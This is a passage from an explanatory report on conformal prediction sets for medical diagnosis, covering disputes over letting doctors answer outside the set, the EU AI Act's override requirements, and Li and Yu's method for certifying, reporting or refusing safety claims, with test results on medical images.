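Probabilities would also help doctors choose among the listed diagnoses. It is unclear how much they would add to a conformal set, because Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities only with the other displays. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the format.

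### The dispute over exits

The argument against letting people answer outside the set is that they seem to do it badly. In the image study, participants with an "Other" button were less accurate than those without one. They failed on sets that contained the correct answer more often than they found the correct answer when it was missing. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez conclude that limiting people's freedom to overrule this kind of system improves their performance.

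Experts may have information that the model lacks. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* lists knowledge that isn't in the data, memory of the wider context and the ability to act in the physical world. A dermatologist, for example, can feel a lesion or ask when it changed. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* adds that people, not AI systems, are accountable for the decision. That is a reason to let doctors reject a set even if this lowers average accuracy a little, because it is hard to hold someone responsible for an answer they were forced to pick from the set.

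The two sides' disagreement about accuracy depends on how often experts find the missing answer, which can be measured. In the earlier invented comparison, the sets contained the correct diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 cases. Removing the "Other" button gained the doctor 26 correct diagnoses in those cases and lost 10 in the other 50. But if the doctor could find the missing diagnosis in 30 of the 50, keeping the button would improve overall accuracy, because it would add 30 correct diagnoses and lose 26. The doctor was right in 30 of those 50 cases when working alone, so the button would help if seeing the wrong set didn't make the doctor forget or doubt what they would otherwise have known.

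If the doctor finds only 20% of the missing diagnoses, as in the original comparison, and otherwise behaves the same, the button becomes worthwhile once coverage falls below about 88%. Several systems tested on data from new hospitals fell below that level. A hospital that removes the button because of a good result at launch may therefore need to put it back after buying a new camera.

A compromise would be to record the doctor's diagnosis first and allow an answer outside the set only if the set lacks that diagnosis. Doctors whose correct first diagnosis is in the set couldn't then switch to a wrong one outside it, and doctors whose first diagnosis is missing could still give it. The rule wouldn't help a doctor who thinks of the right disease only after reading the list. Collaborative prediction sets do something similar by keeping most of the doctor's own suggestions, but no experiment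 described here tests this rule.

#### The legal duty to allow overrides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Under the same article, overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

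These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, a group that included medical devices when the Act passed.

A screen that forces doctors to choose from the set would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The off switch that Straitouri and colleagues proposed for extreme circumstances might satisfy the article, which mentions the decision not to use a system, but only if doctors could use the switch for an individual patient. The law doesn't require an "Other" button on every screen, so a hospital could probably make leaving the set a separate step, such as closing the aid and entering a diagnosis in the ordinary record. That might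 discourage some doctors from leaving the set needlessly, but it could also discourage them from leaving when the correct diagnosis is missing.

### Certifying, reporting or refusing

A set that omits the correct diagnosis does little harm if the doctor still takes the right action. For example, a doctor shown a set with melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma could still refer a patient with basal cell carcinoma to a specialist. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) therefore measures how often patients with a severe disease would get a harmful action. In its skin test, the severe diseases are melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and the harmful action is routine follow-up.

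They start from Wang and Dobriban's method, which chooses a set and an action together, and add a penalty for harmful actions when a severe disease is likely. Different penalties and coverage settings produce many candidate policies, meaning rules that give every patient a set and an action. Separate past cases then test whether each policy has at least 95% coverage and keeps harmful actions below a limit, such as 5% of severe cases. There are three possible results:

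- The system certifies a policy that passes both tests with enough statistical confidence.
- If no policy passes, it reports the best available one and describes the weaker evidence for it.
- It refuses to certify safety for any group of patients, such as those with melanoma, that lacks enough evidence.

The refusal concerns a claim about a group, and the system still gives advice for the individual patient. For one melanoma photograph, it listed melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and recommended urgent specialist care, but it also reported insufficient evidence for a 1% limit for melanoma patients. A doctor might doubt the recommendation because of that message, although the recommendation was right in this case.

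| Past images | Harmful actions without the penalty | With the penalty | Average length of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.68% | 0.54% | 1.7 of 4 labels |
| Skin lesions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 6.2 of 8 labels |
| Retinas from a new source | 0% | 0% | 4.4 of 5 labels |

On the chest X-rays, the gain in safety came with a rise in average loss, which also counts unnecessary precautions, from 0.39 to 1.18. The skin sets listed more than three-quarters of the possible labels, so they would do little to help a doctor choose a diagnosis, but Li and Yu use the sets mainly to choose actions.

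Certifying a policy as safe takes many cases, even when no errors occur. With a 5% limit, the system certified its policies for the chest X-rays and for the skin lesions as a whole, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, even though none of the 42 test patients with that cancer had received a harmful action. If the true rate of harmful actions were 5%, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 42 cases, and testing many policies at once requires even stronger evidence. With a 1% limit, the system certified nothing. The skin test would have needed at least 1,015 severe cases without an error, and it had 344.

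Adding an option to refer the patient to someone else lowered the average loss on the X-rays. When the penalty for referring was lowest, however, the system referred every patient. A system can avoid almost any error by handing off the decision, so a hospital would have to count the referrals and check whether it has enough specialists to see those patients.

All of these results come from calculations on past images, under the assumption that doctors follow the recommended action. Li and Yu propose first running the system silently alongside normal care, then studying its use under clinicians' supervision. The second study would measure how often doctors override the advice, how long patients wait for specialist care and what happens to them.
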